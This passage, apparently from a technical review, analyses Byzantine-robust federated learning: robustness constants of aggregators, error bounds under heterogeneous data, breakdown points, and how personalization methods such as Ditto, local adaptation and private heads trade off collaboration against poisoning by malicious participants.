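The theory is also hard to apply to collaborative learning. If the data points are training examples, someone has to see them all, but participants keep their data private, which is why Raynal and Troncoso exclude defenses that inspect training data from their analysis. If the data points are updates, one per participant, the theory requires d/α of them, so training a model with a million parameters when 80% of participants are honest would need 1.25 million participants. The genuine points must also come from the same distribution as the verified ones, which rules out heterogeneous data.

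### Unequal data and the supply of trusted examples

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out that when participants have heterogeneous data, weighting them equally can leave some classes underrepresented, even after a server has removed all attackers.

Parsa and colleagues' method needs no trusted dataset. The server takes a trial step, asks every participant for its loss and gradient at the new model, and adjusts the participants' weights accordingly. It then keeps a fixed number of participants and limits the weight of each. Parsa and colleagues report better results than existing defenses, especially with very heterogeneous data and many attackers. But the server relies on reported losses, which attackers can invent. It also lowers the weight of participants that report high losses, which could penalize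 an honest participant with unusual cases unless its gradient agrees well with the others'. These results do not show how FLTrust's trusted set would fare against newer adaptive attacks on very heterogeneous data.

A trusted dataset means the server doesn't have to rely on participants' reports, but someone has to supply it. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew it at random from the participants' combined data, which a server cannot do when privacy is the reason for collaborating. They suggest that a company could collect its own examples, and mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a dataset for next-word prediction. A company could also cheaply hire people to label a hundred digits. However, employees may write differently from customers, and scans of a rare disease cannot be produced on request.

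Hospitals could ask some patients to let them share their records with the server. The patients who agree may not be typical, and a hundred records would probably not include anyone with a rare condition. Public datasets avoid the question of consent but may come from other scanners or populations. Cao and colleagues also warn that an insider, or whoever publishes data on the internet, could poison the trusted set itself.

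In decentralized learning, each participant would have to use its own data as the trusted set. A hospital with a small but balanced sample would be in a similar position to FLTrust's server, but a clinic that has seen only two conditions out of ten would be much closer to the right-hand side of the table on biased trusted sets.

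## Limiting the damage without identifying the attackers

A clinic that has seen only two conditions out of ten cannot reliably tell a harmful update from a helpful one. It can still benefit from collaboration if the aggregator keeps the combined update close to the average of the honest ones, whoever the attackers are. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues note in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) that in some cases no algorithm can identify the faulty participants. Much of the theory therefore studies how far attackers can move the result. This kind of robustness differs from success in Raynal and Troncoso's R-IND game, where a participant must classify each update as benign or malicious.

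### Staying close to the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregator F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the group's average. The left side is the aggregator's squared error, and the right side is κ times the spread of the group's updates. The condition covers every group of n − f because the aggregator does not know which one is honest.

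In the earlier example, the honest updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 have a spread of 0.005. An aggregator with κ = 1 must return a value within about 0.07 of 1.0, whatever the fifth participant sends. Plain averaging has no finite κ.

The definition assumes an honest majority, f < n/2, since nothing indicates which of two equally large groups to trust. Even then, no aggregator can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 90 participants send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are attackers, the honest updates have no spread, so the aggregator must return 0. But the attackers could instead be ten of those who sent 0. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11, and the spread is about 0.099. The aggregator still returns 0, which gives a squared error of about 0.012. This is 0.125 times the spread, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 10/80. The aggregator has ignored ten honest participants with unusual data,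 but the resulting error is limited.

The table gives the proven κ for common rules, using formulas listed in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | κ with 10% attackers | κ as the share of attackers approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.125 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 0 |
| Centered clipping, ideal threshold | 1.0 | 0 |
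| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 4 |
| Krum | 6.75 | 6 |

The values for Krum and the medians stay high because these rules can miss the average even when nobody is attacking, as in the earlier example where each participant sends +1 or −1. Allouah and colleagues correct this with nearest neighbor mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. Suppose five honest participants send +1, four send −1, and one attacker also sends +1. The honest average is 0.11, but the median is 1. After mixing, the six updates at +1 become 0.33 and the four at −1 become 0.11, so the median is 0.33. They prove that with mixing, all the rules in the table have a κ of order f/n, except clipping, which they do not analyze.

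A limit on the error in one round does not by itself rule out that small shifts add up over many rounds. For gradient descent in which each participant uses all its data, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the server can output a model with

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + C/T

Here L is the honest participants' average loss, ζ² is the bound on heterogeneity, and C depends on the starting point and the smoothness of the loss. The first term does not grow with the number of rounds, because honest gradients pull the model back. For example, if the honest loss is x²/2, the honest gradient is x. Attackers who can shift the aggregate by 0.1 push the model from 0 to 0.1. There the honest gradient cancels their push, so the model stays at 0.1 however long training lasts. Raynal and Troncoso's upper bound of δ × τ on the total shift does not account for this pull.

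The guarantee concerns the average loss, and honest participants' updates do little to correct the model on inputs that few of them have. The guarantee can therefore hold even when an attacker slowly inserts a backdoor on rare inputs, as in the attacks that Lycklama and colleagues demonstrated. For neural networks, a small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good model.

### How much of the benefit remains

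Suppose all participants draw their data from the same distribution and want to estimate a single number, such as an average blood value. Each has m examples with variance σ², so a participant working alone has an expected squared error of σ²/m.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, prove a lower limit on the error when attackers are present, assuming only that the variance of the data is bounded. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, give this limit for the squared error as being of the order of

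((f + 1)/n) · σ²/m

With n = 100 and f = 10, and ignoring constants, this is 0.11 · σ²/m, so collaboration can cut the squared error about 9-fold. If the participants knew who the attackers were, they could average the 90 honest estimates and cut it 90-fold. Not knowing therefore makes the error about ten times larger, but collaboration is still worthwhile. A clinic with 200 records would do about as well as it would alone with 1,800.

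Adding participants hardly helps if the share of attackers stays the same. With 10% attackers, (f + 1)/n equals 0.1 + 1/n, so the improvement can't exceed 10-fold no matter how large the group is.

The limit is less strict for well-behaved data. Yin and colleagues prove a lower limit for normally distributed data that, for the squared error of a single number, is of the order of

((f/n)² + 1/n) · σ²/m

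The table shows the largest possible reduction in squared error with 10% attackers, again ignoring constants.

| Participants | Attackers known | Attackers unknown, only variance bounded | Attackers unknown, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90-fold | 9-fold | 50-fold |
| 1,000 | 900-fold | 9.9-fold | 91-fold |
| 10,000 | 9,000-fold | 10-fold | 99-fold |

The two limits differ because of rare, extreme values. If only the variance is bounded, a few honest participants may hold very large values that contribute substantially to the true mean. Attackers can imitate these participants, and an aggregator that discards all such values to exclude the attackers gets the mean wrong. Normally distributed data contain hardly any extreme values, so discarding outliers introduces much less error.

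The constants can matter a great deal in practice. For a single number, the upper bound of Allouah and colleagues on the squared error under full collaboration is about

3 · (κ + 1/(n − f − 1)) · σ²/m

In the example with 100 participants, this bound guarantees a 2.5-fold improvement over working alone if κ has its lowest possible value, 0.125. With κ = 0.84, the value proved for the trimmed mean, the bound is about 2.5 times σ²/m, so it does not guarantee any improvement. Both figures are for the worst case, and a rule may do much better against an actual attack.

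Yin and colleagues tested one such attack on handwritten digits, with the images divided randomly among 40 participants. Two participants replaced every label y with 9 − y and otherwise followed the protocol. The attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%, both without identifying the attackers.

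For models with many parameters, the 10-fold cap need not apply. Suppose a model has d parameters with equal noise σ² in each. The squared error of working alone is then dσ²/m, and Zhu and colleagues' limit becomes

((f + d)/n) · σ²/m

With d = 1,000 and f = 10, the attackers account for only ten parts in 1,010, because they can push the estimate in one direction while collaboration averages out noise in all thousand. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median lose this advantage. In the worst case, the attackers' part of their error also grows with d, so the 10-fold cap applies again. Zhu and colleagues' protocols come within logarithmic factors of the limit for losses with a single, well-defined minimum. The server's computing time for the basic protocols grows at least as fast as d³, which is impractical for neural networks, though Zhu and colleagues point to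 faster versions.

Raynal and Troncoso argue that any filter that leaves room for learning also leaves room for manipulation. The limits for identically distributed data are consistent with this, since the attackers' influence disappears only when f = 0. But the room for manipulation can be small compared with the benefit. The possible improvement also does not depend on m, so a participant with 20 examples can gain by the same factor as one with 20,000. Participants with little data can benefit in this setting even if they cannot recognize any malicious updates.

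### An error that more data does not remove

In the example of 90 participants who send 0 and ten who send 1, more data would resolve the uncertainty if all honest participants drew from the same distribution. The honest participants' averages would move closer together, and attackers would have to send values close to those averages or stand out. But if the ten treat different patients from the other 90, their average can remain at 1 however many records they have.

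Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a lower limit on the error in such cases. In the form given in *Fixing by Mixing*, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of the honest loss below the order of

(f/n) · ζ²

With 10% attackers, this floor is about a tenth of ζ². More examples per participant or more training rounds don't lower it, and adding participants lowers it only if the share of attackers falls. If the floor is high enough, a participant may do better by training alone or by relying only partly on the others.

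The floor also remains when participants exchange models directly. In El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui's *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each participant requests models from a few randomly chosen others in every round. This greatly reduces communication, and the method worked on image classification with up to 20% attackers. But its error bound still contains ζ² multiplied by roughly the largest share of attackers that any honest participant is likely to draw. In a small sample, that share can be well above the share in the whole network.

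Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack, which exploits heterogeneity by having all attackers copy the updates of one honest participant. No test of an individual update can expose the attackers, because the honest participant sends the same update. In an experiment on digits with 25 participants, five of them attackers, accuracy with non-IID data fell to 37% under Krum, 64% under the coordinate-wise median and 79% under the geometric median. It was 93% under plain averaging, where the attack only gives one participant's data six times the usual weight, and 92% under centered clipping. With IID data, all five rules stayed above 90%.

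Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can avoid the floor and reach the exact optimum if heterogeneity is mild, or if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data. When a model fits all the data perfectly, every honest gradient is zero, so the honest updates have no spread in which attackers can hide. However, a model that fits all the training data may still perform poorly on new patients.

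### When a minority of attackers is enough

A constant bound ζ² on heterogeneity is unrealistic even for simple models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest participants and one parameter θ, in which one participant's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. Their spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant when θ is large enough. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a bound that can grow with the average gradient:

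average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

Here Lᵢ is participant i's loss and L the honest average. With B = 0, this is the earlier bound, with G² in place of ζ². Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give any guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, the share of attackers at which all guarantees fail. It is one half only if B = 0.

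For example, suppose a parameter matters only for a rare condition. A share p of the honest participants treat patients with the condition and send the gradient g for this parameter, while the others send 0. The average is pg, and the spread is p(1 − p)g², so B² = (1 − p)/p. The breakdown point is then p/(1 + p), the fraction at which attackers are as numerous as the honest participants who treat the condition. It is 50% if all honest participants treat the condition, 33% if half do, and 10% if one in nine does. In the last case, with 100 participants, ten attackers face ten honest participants who treat the condition, and the other 80 have no information about which group is right.

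The proof uses a similar construction, in which f participants have losses that are lowest at a point z, another f have losses that are lowest at 0, and the remaining n − 2f have nearly flat losses. Either of the first two groups could be the attackers. At or above the breakdown point, the remaining participants' losses can be flat enough for z to lie arbitrarily far from 0, so any answer is badly wrong for at least one of these two possibilities.

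Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ is the minimum curvature of the honest loss. With ten attackers among 100 participants, the middle factor is 0.125 for B² = 0, rises to 1 for B² = 7, and grows without limit as B² approaches 8.

These are worst cases, and training can succeed on very heterogeneous data. Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression model with three attackers and seven honest participants, each holding a single data point. The trimmed mean with nearest-neighbor mixing worked against four standard attacks, although the older theory gave no guarantee for this task.

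Wang and colleagues prove a breakdown point of one half for centered clipping and for a rule of their own, but they assume a constant bound on heterogeneity (B = 0), so this does not contradict the lower figures. A breakdown point also doesn't measure how large the error is just below it. The κ they prove for clipping is 1.0 with 10% attackers but about 1,400 with nine attackers among 19 participants. In a simulation with those numbers, they placed the honest updates around (0, 0) and the malicious ones around (10, 10). Clipping moved away from the honest average even when it started there, because a clipped update still affects the result. Their own rule ignores updates beyond the threshold, and it approached the honest average. But the threshold must be wide enough to include honest participants with unusual data, so the server has to estimate how much honest updates differ.

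### What must be replaceable

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) studied when the participants can find exactly the model they would have found if the attackers had never taken part. As *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) explains, this is possible if and only if the participants' losses have a property called 2f-redundancy. For every group S of n − f participants and every subgroup Ŝ of at least n − 2f of them, the best models must be the same:

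argmin Σ_{i∈Ŝ} Lᵢ(x) = argmin Σ_{i∈S} Lᵢ(x)

With 100 participants and ten attackers, any 80 participants must therefore lead to the same best model as any 90 that include them. Suppose instead that adding data from ten specialist hospitals to the data from 80 other participants changes the best model, and that the remaining ten participants each report the same loss for every model. If the ten reporting constant losses are the attackers, the right answer is the best model for the 80 and the specialists together. If the specialists are the attackers, the right answer is the best model for the 80 alone. The aggregator receives the same messages in both cases, so no aggregator can be right in both.

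*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) states the same requirement for networks without a server. Because real data are noisy, two groups will rarely have exactly the same best model. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a relaxed version in which the best models may differ by a small amount. That amount determines how accurate the result can be.

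This is another form of the conflict between robustness and learning, but it restricts what participants can contribute, not what they can gain. Suppose 30 hospitals have ample, similar data on a disease that a small clinic has never seen. The clinic has a high learning potential, and the hospitals' data can still be redundant, since any ten could drop out without changing the best model. But if only five hospitals have data on the disease, ten attackers can contradict them, and no aggregator can guarantee that the clinic learns from the five. Exact robustness therefore rules out learning what only a few participants know.

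According to the survey, Gupta and Vaidya consider such redundancy natural in many applications, including distributed sensing and learning. It is plausible when many devices observe similar things, but much less so for specialist hospitals, which are valuable to the other participants because they have cases nobody else has.

### When a weighted mean withstands poisoning

The theory so far assumes that attackers can send anything. Some attackers can only falsify their labels, for example users of a social network who mark harmful posts as safe while the standard software computes their updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that a weighted mean can do better than robust aggregators against such attackers in decentralized learning.

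Falsified labels limit how far a malicious gradient can lie from the honest average. Let A be that largest distance, and let ξ be the largest distance of any honest gradient. In terms of the squared gradient, the long-run errors are of the order of

- (share of attackers in the whole network)² · A² for the weighted mean
- (largest share of attackers among the models any honest participant combines)² · ξ² for the best rules in a broad class of robust aggregators

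With very heterogeneous data, A and ξ are of similar size, because an honest participant who has only sevens looks about as unusual as a participant with false labels. Which method is better then depends on the shares. In the weighted mean, the weights on the models a participant receives add up to 1, and so do the weights on the copies of its own model that it sends. An attacker therefore cannot gain overall influence by having many neighbors.

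Peng and colleagues tested ten participants, one of them an attacker with reversed digit labels, in several networks. In one, the nine honest participants formed a chain and the attacker was connected to all of them. The attacker made up 1/10 of the whole network, but each participant at the ends of the chain combined only three models, its own, one neighbor's and the attacker's, so the attacker's share there was 1/3. The squared shares are 0.01 and about 0.11. When each participant had images of only one digit, the weighted mean was the most accurate method in this network, and several robust rules lost much of their accuracy. The weighted mean also did best when the attacker's position split the honest participants into separate groups.

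When the data were identically distributed, some robust rules did better than the weighted mean on the chain network. Honest participants' updates are similar in that case, so limiting outliers removes little useful information. The result agrees with Yin and colleagues' experiment, in which false labels from two of 40 participants lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 11 percentage points.

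None of this protects a weighted mean against an attacker who can send arbitrary numbers. Peng and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover an attacker who falsifies images, which may produce far larger gradients than false labels alone.

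## Choosing how far to rely on other participants

When honest participants' data differ, even the best robust aggregator leaves an error that more data does not remove. A participant that adopts the joint model takes on all of this error, but it can take on less by giving the joint result only partial weight. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah and colleagues calculate what that weight should be.

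### Mixing two estimates

Suppose each participant wants to know the average blood value of its own patients, and the true averages differ between participants. Participant i computes the average ŷᵢ of its own m examples and mixes it with the output of a robust aggregator F:

yᵢ = (1 − λ) · ŷᵢ + λ · F(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ)

The weight λ is the collaboration level. The participant works alone at λ = 0 and adopts the joint estimate at λ = 1. For example, its final estimate is 10.8 if its own average is 12, the joint estimate is 10 and λ is 0.6.

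Proposition 1 bounds the expected squared error of yᵢ. With many honest participants, the bound is approximately

3 · [ (1 − λ)² · σ²/m + λ² · Δᵢ² + λ² · κ · (σ²/m + Δ²) ]

Here σ² is the variance of each participant's data, and κ is the aggregator's robustness constant. Δᵢ is the distance between participant i's true mean and the average of the honest participants' true means, and Δ² is the average of Δᵢ² over the honest participants.

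- **Local sampling error**, (1 − λ)² · σ²/m. A small sample gives a noisy average, and the participant keeps less of that noise as λ grows.
- **Distance from the honest average**, λ² · Δᵢ². Even without attackers, the joint estimate aims at the group's mean and not at the participant's own.
- **Attacker-induced error**, λ² · κ · (σ²/m + Δ²). The expression in parentheses is the expected spread of the honest averages, which limits how far attackers can move the result.

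The factor of 3 covers the case where all three errors point in the same direction. It is hardly needed for the average error over many honest participants, because an attack that moves the joint estimate away from some participants' true means moves it toward others'.

Minimizing the bound gives the best λ:

λ∗ = (σ²/m) / [ (1 + κ) · σ²/m + Δᵢ² + κΔ² ]

Allouah and colleagues' simulations use n = 600 participants, f = 100 attackers, σ = 15 and true means with a standard deviation of σ_h = 2. For a typical participant, Δᵢ² and Δ² are both about σ_h² = 4. The lowest possible κ is 100/400 = 0.25. The table gives the bound on the squared error for these values, without the factor of 3.

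| Local samples | Working alone | Full collaboration | Best λ | Error at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.25 | 7.8 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 1.13 | 5.3 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.113 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.110 |

Small changes in κ have little effect on these values of λ. A κ of 0.2, slightly better than any aggregator can achieve here, would raise the first value only to 0.61.

The error falls by a fraction almost exactly equal to λ∗, so collaboration removes 59% of it with 20 samples and 2% with 2,000. Raynal and Troncoso also conclude that participants with plenty of data gain little, but they argue from the ability to recognize malicious updates. In this calculation, which involves no attempt to recognize them, the gain is small because a large sample has so little noise that even small differences between participants outweigh it. The calculation also leads to a different conclusion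 about participants with little data, who gain the most even though they cannot tell who the attackers are.

The benefit shrinks mainly because participants' true means differ, more than because of attackers. Without attackers (κ = 0), the best λ would still fall from 0.74 to 0.22 to 0.03. If all participants had the same true mean, it would be 0.8 for every sample size, because the noise in the local and joint estimates would shrink at the same rate.

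Participants in the same group should also choose different levels. With 20 samples, the best λ is 0.75 for a participant whose true mean equals the group's, but 0.36 for one whose true mean is 4 away from it.

### What the simulations found

Allouah and colleagues simulated this task with normally distributed data and ran each setting 20 times. They combined nearest-neighbor mixing with the trimmed mean, and the attackers reversed the signs of their estimates.

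With 150 attackers and 20 local samples, the right λ halved the error of local-only estimation. This agrees well with the formula, which gives a best λ of 0.49 and an error reduction of 49% when f = 150 and κ has its lowest possible value, 150/300 = 0.5. Under the same assumptions, full collaboration could have an error of 11.6, slightly more than the 11.25 of working alone, so a participant that considered only these two options would see no reason to collaborate.

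The best λ fell as the participants' true means moved further apart and rose as their data became noisier. With 100 attackers, it stayed below 1 even for the noisiest data. The formula's predictions followed similar trends to the best values in the simulations, but the researchers found those best values by comparing estimates with the true means, which real participants do not know. Attackers who do more than reverse signs could also lower the best λ.

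### From averages to classifiers

For classification, participant i minimizes 1 − λ times its own loss plus λ times the honest participants' average loss. Each round has four steps.

1. The participant sends its current model to everyone.
2. The others return gradients of their own losses at that model, and attackers return whatever they like.
3. The participant combines the gradients with a robust aggregator.
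4. It takes a step along (1 − λ) times its own gradient plus λ times the combined one.

Every participant runs this procedure for its own model, so 100 participants need 100 parallel training runs. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient and use the algorithm mainly to study what collaboration can achieve.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that

- each participant's loss on its own data is smooth and strongly convex, which means it has a single, well-defined minimum;
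- the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most G²;
- the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1;
- the allowed parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set, with the best model in its interior.

After enough rounds, with high probability, the participant's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

C · λ²κG² + 2λΦ + 4β · √( (1 − λ + λ/(n − f))²/m + λ²/(m(n − f)) )

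The first term is the attackers' contribution, where C depends on the curvature of the losses. Φ, in the second term, is an upper bound on how much any model's expected loss can differ between the participant's own distribution and the honest average. The third term is the sampling error, which falls from 4β/√m at λ = 0 to about 4β/√(m(n − f)) at λ = 1, as if the participant had the examples of all n − f honest participants. The factor β grows with the flexibility of the class of models.

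Ignoring constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues approximate the best λ by

λ∗ ≈ ( √(d/m) − Φ ) / ( (f/n) · G² )

and set it to 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to models with numerical outputs. For example, let d = 100, Φ = 0.1, f/n = 0.1 and G² = 10. The best λ is then 0.4 with 400 local examples, 0.1 with 2,500 and 0 with 10,000.

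Allouah and colleagues tested the algorithm on handwritten digits with 20 participants, some of whom attacked by sending gradients with reversed signs. When participants had little data and there were three or six attackers, a λ strictly between 0 and 1 gave the highest accuracy. With nine attackers, full collaboration gave an accuracy below 50%, and reducing λ raised it considerably. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the participants trained a neural network, whose loss is not convex.

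### When local-only training wins

According to the approximation for classifiers, local-only training is best once Φ exceeds √(d/m), that is, when the participant's data differ from the others' by more than its own sampling error. But the formula minimizes an upper bound, so it does not prove that collaboration is useless beyond this point. In the mean-estimation bound, the best λ never reaches zero, although 0.02 is practically the same as zero.

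Local-only training beats full collaboration much sooner. In the example with 100 attackers, it does so once a participant has at least 34 local samples, if the attackers cause as much error as the bound allows. In an experiment on detecting phishing websites, Allouah and colleagues also found that the more data participants had, the fewer attackers it took to make training alone the better choice.

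These results depend on what the participant wants its model to do. Allouah and colleagues assume that the model only has to handle inputs like those in the participant's own data, and each test set in their classification experiments has the same mix of classes as the participant's training data. A clinic that has seen two conditions but needs a model for ten has a different goal. If it followed the formulas, it would rely little on the other participants because their data look so different from its own, even though those data cover the conditions it hasn't seen. Raynal and Troncoso measure success over the whole population the model must serve, so for this clinic, partial collaboration does not resolve the conflict they describe.

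### Finding λ without knowing the attackers

A participant can estimate σ²/m from its own examples, but the other quantities in the formula depend on the rest of the group. It cannot observe honest participants' true means, and it does not know which estimates it receives are honest. Attackers who send widely scattered values make the group look more diverse than it is, and a participant that believes them will choose a λ that is too low. Attackers who stay close to the participant's own estimate have the opposite effect. The participant must also assume a maximum number of attackers, and the guarantee behind κ no longer holds if there are more.

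Setting λ too low is safer than setting it too high. The mean-estimation bound is quadratic in λ, so any value between zero and twice the best one gives a lower bound than working alone. With 200 local samples, that range extends to 0.35. A rough guess can also give most of the benefit. With 20 samples, a λ of 0.4 gives an error of 5.3, compared with 4.6 at the best λ and 11.25 when working alone.

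A participant training a classifier can set aside some of its examples, train models at several values of λ and keep the one that does best on those examples. If λ = 0 is among the candidates, the participant can fall back on local-only training when an attack has ruined the models trained at other values. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 test examples are enough to measure the error rates of five candidates to within 23 percentage points with 95% confidence. This would be enough to detect a useless joint model, but not to tell whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the better value of λ. Measuring the error rates to within 5 percentage points takes about 1,060 examples, which a participant with little data would rather use for training.

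Local validation would not help the clinic with two conditions, since its test examples cannot show any damage or benefit on the other eight.

### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each participant train a private model alongside the joint one. The participants train the joint model w as usual. At the same time, each looks for a private model v that minimizes

(loss of v on its own data) + (q/2) · ‖v − w‖²

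The second part penalizes moving away from the joint model. With q = 0, the participant trains alone, and as q grows, v approaches w. Participants never send their private models, so Ditto needs no more communication than ordinary federated learning.

When the task is to estimate a mean and the loss is half the squared distance to the local average, the solution is the same mixture as before, with λ = q/(1 + q). Without attackers, Li and colleagues' formula for the best q gives the same λ as Allouah and colleagues' formula with κ = 0. Li and colleagues' analysis of attacks is much more limited, because it assumes that malicious values scatter more widely than honest ones but around the same center, so they largely cancel out in an average. In the example, 100 such attackers among 600 participants, with values scattered ten times as widely as the honest ones, lower the best λ only from 0.74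 to 0.73. Attackers who all push in the same direction can do far more damage.

The experiments include stronger attacks. The table gives the average accuracy for honest participants on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. In a model-replacement attack, malicious participants scale up their updates enough to dominate the average.

| Attack | Joint model | Local-only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
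| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Random labels, 50% attackers | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Random labels, 80% attackers | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Model replacement, 10% attackers | 51.7% | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| Model replacement, 20% attackers | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto's private models remained useful even when the joint model was worse than local-only training, but collaborating brought no benefit when 20% of participants attempted model replacement. Ditto can also train the joint model with a robust aggregator. In a separate comparison, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% when 10% of participants attempted model replacement, and from 65.0% to 67.2% when 20% did. With 20%, the clipped joint model alone was only 6.1% accurate.

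Li and colleagues let each participant choose q from three values using its own validation data. But they assumed that participants knew whether an attack was strong, and offered lower values when it was. Participants with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value that also depended on whether the attack was strong. The results are therefore somewhat optimistic for participants who must judge an attack's strength themselves. Li and colleagues did not test backdoors, which a private model could inherit from the joint model without losing accuracy on local validation data.

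### Adapting the joint model afterward

A participant can also wait until joint training is over and then continue training on its own data. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, studied this approach because a participant can use it without anyone else's cooperation. They compared several techniques:

- fine-tuning, which retrains all parameters or only the last layer;
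- multi-task learning, which penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most to the joint model;
- knowledge distillation, which keeps the adapted model's outputs close to the joint model's.

The amount of adaptation plays a similar role to λ. With no further training, the participant uses the joint model unchanged. If the loss has a single minimum, unlimited fine-tuning of all parameters leads to the same model the participant would have trained alone, so the participant has to stop early or use a penalty to keep any benefit from collaboration.

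In one experiment, 80,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word. With the coordinate-wise median as the aggregator, the joint model was less accurate than the user's own model for 52% of users. Adapting the joint model with the technique that worked best for each user reduced this share to about 19%. In an image-classification experiment with 100 participants, the share fell from 34% to zero.

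Yu and colleagues suggest that the median kept some users with unusual writing from contributing to the joint model at all, which made the model too poor a starting point for adaptation to help them enough. On average, adaptation recovered only part of the accuracy lost to robust aggregation, although they say it compensates for the loss. On word prediction, the median lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and adaptation raised it by 2.1. On images, the figures were 11.9 and 6.3.

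These experiments had no attackers, so they do not show whether adaptation removes the effects of poisoning. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning after a model-replacement attack by 20% of participants. Fine-tuning improved on the joint model, but Ditto did better, even though Li and colleagues picked the best number of fine-tuning steps for each participant. They suggest that Ditto's private models benefit from the joint model early in training, before the attackers have corrupted it.

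### Sharing everything except the last layer

Participants can share some layers and keep others private instead of mixing whole models. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the shared layers turn each input into a short list of features, called a representation. Each participant has its own final layer, or head, that turns these features into predictions. In every round, a participant fits its head to its own data, then uses separate examples to compute an update for the shared layers only. The server uses a robust aggregator to combine these updates.

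Giving each participant a separate head on top of shared layers can avoid the error floor that heterogeneity causes. Suppose two hospitals use the same features of a scan but draw different conclusions from them. In a single model, their updates would keep pulling the parameters in different directions, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. With separate heads, both hospitals can fit their data using the same shared layers. Once those layers are right, the hospitals' updates conflict only because of noise. Toso and colleagues prove an error bound with no permanent heterogeneity term, as all its terms shrink when participants train for more rounds or collect more data.

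The proof requires that one representation suits every honest participant, that training starts close to it and stays there, and that κ is small enough. One term in the bound grows with the ratio of shared parameters to examples per participant. In the experiment on color photographs, the network had several hundred thousand parameters and each participant had 500 training examples, so the bound provides little assurance for such networks.

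That experiment had 100 honest participants, each with photographs from two classes. In every round, 50 of them and five attackers took part. When the attackers copied one honest participant's updates, a single joint model was 46% to 47% accurate, while shared layers with private heads reached 88.5%. On handwritten characters, private heads raised accuracy from about 70% to 92% under the same attack.

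Toso and colleagues did not compare this with local-only training, which can do very well when each participant only has to distinguish two classes. They divided the photographs in the same way as *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), which reports 89.8% accuracy for local-only training. Differences in training could easily explain the gap of about one percentage point between that figure and theirs, but the comparison suggests that participants gained little or nothing from each other's data. The improvement over the joint model may come almost entirely from letting each participant specialize in its own two classes.

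A split with five classes per participant would be a better test, because local-only training reaches just 70.7% there. Even a large gain on that split would not extend to classes a participant has never seen, since the participant has no examples of them to train its head on.

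## What filtering costs honest participants

A participant that mixes its own model with the joint one, or adapts the joint model afterward, benefits from other participants' data only if that data influenced the joint model. Robust aggregators discount updates that differ from most of the others, so they can exclude some honest data. Filtering can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks.

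### How the median drops rare classes

Suppose 20 participants train a digit classifier and only three of them have examples of sevens. For a parameter that affects only sevens, those three send a gradient of −1 and the other 17 send 0. The average is −0.15, so plain averaging moves the parameter a little in every round until the model recognizes sevens. The median is 0 in every round, so using the median instead never moves the parameter.

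Karimireddy and colleagues produced this effect in an experiment without attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by digit, and gave each participant an equal slice. With 24 participants, about 12 would have only the most common digit, and about three would have all the images of the seven rarest digits. The table gives test accuracy.

| Rule | IID data | Imbalanced data, sorted by digit | The same, with bucketing |
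|---|---|---|---|
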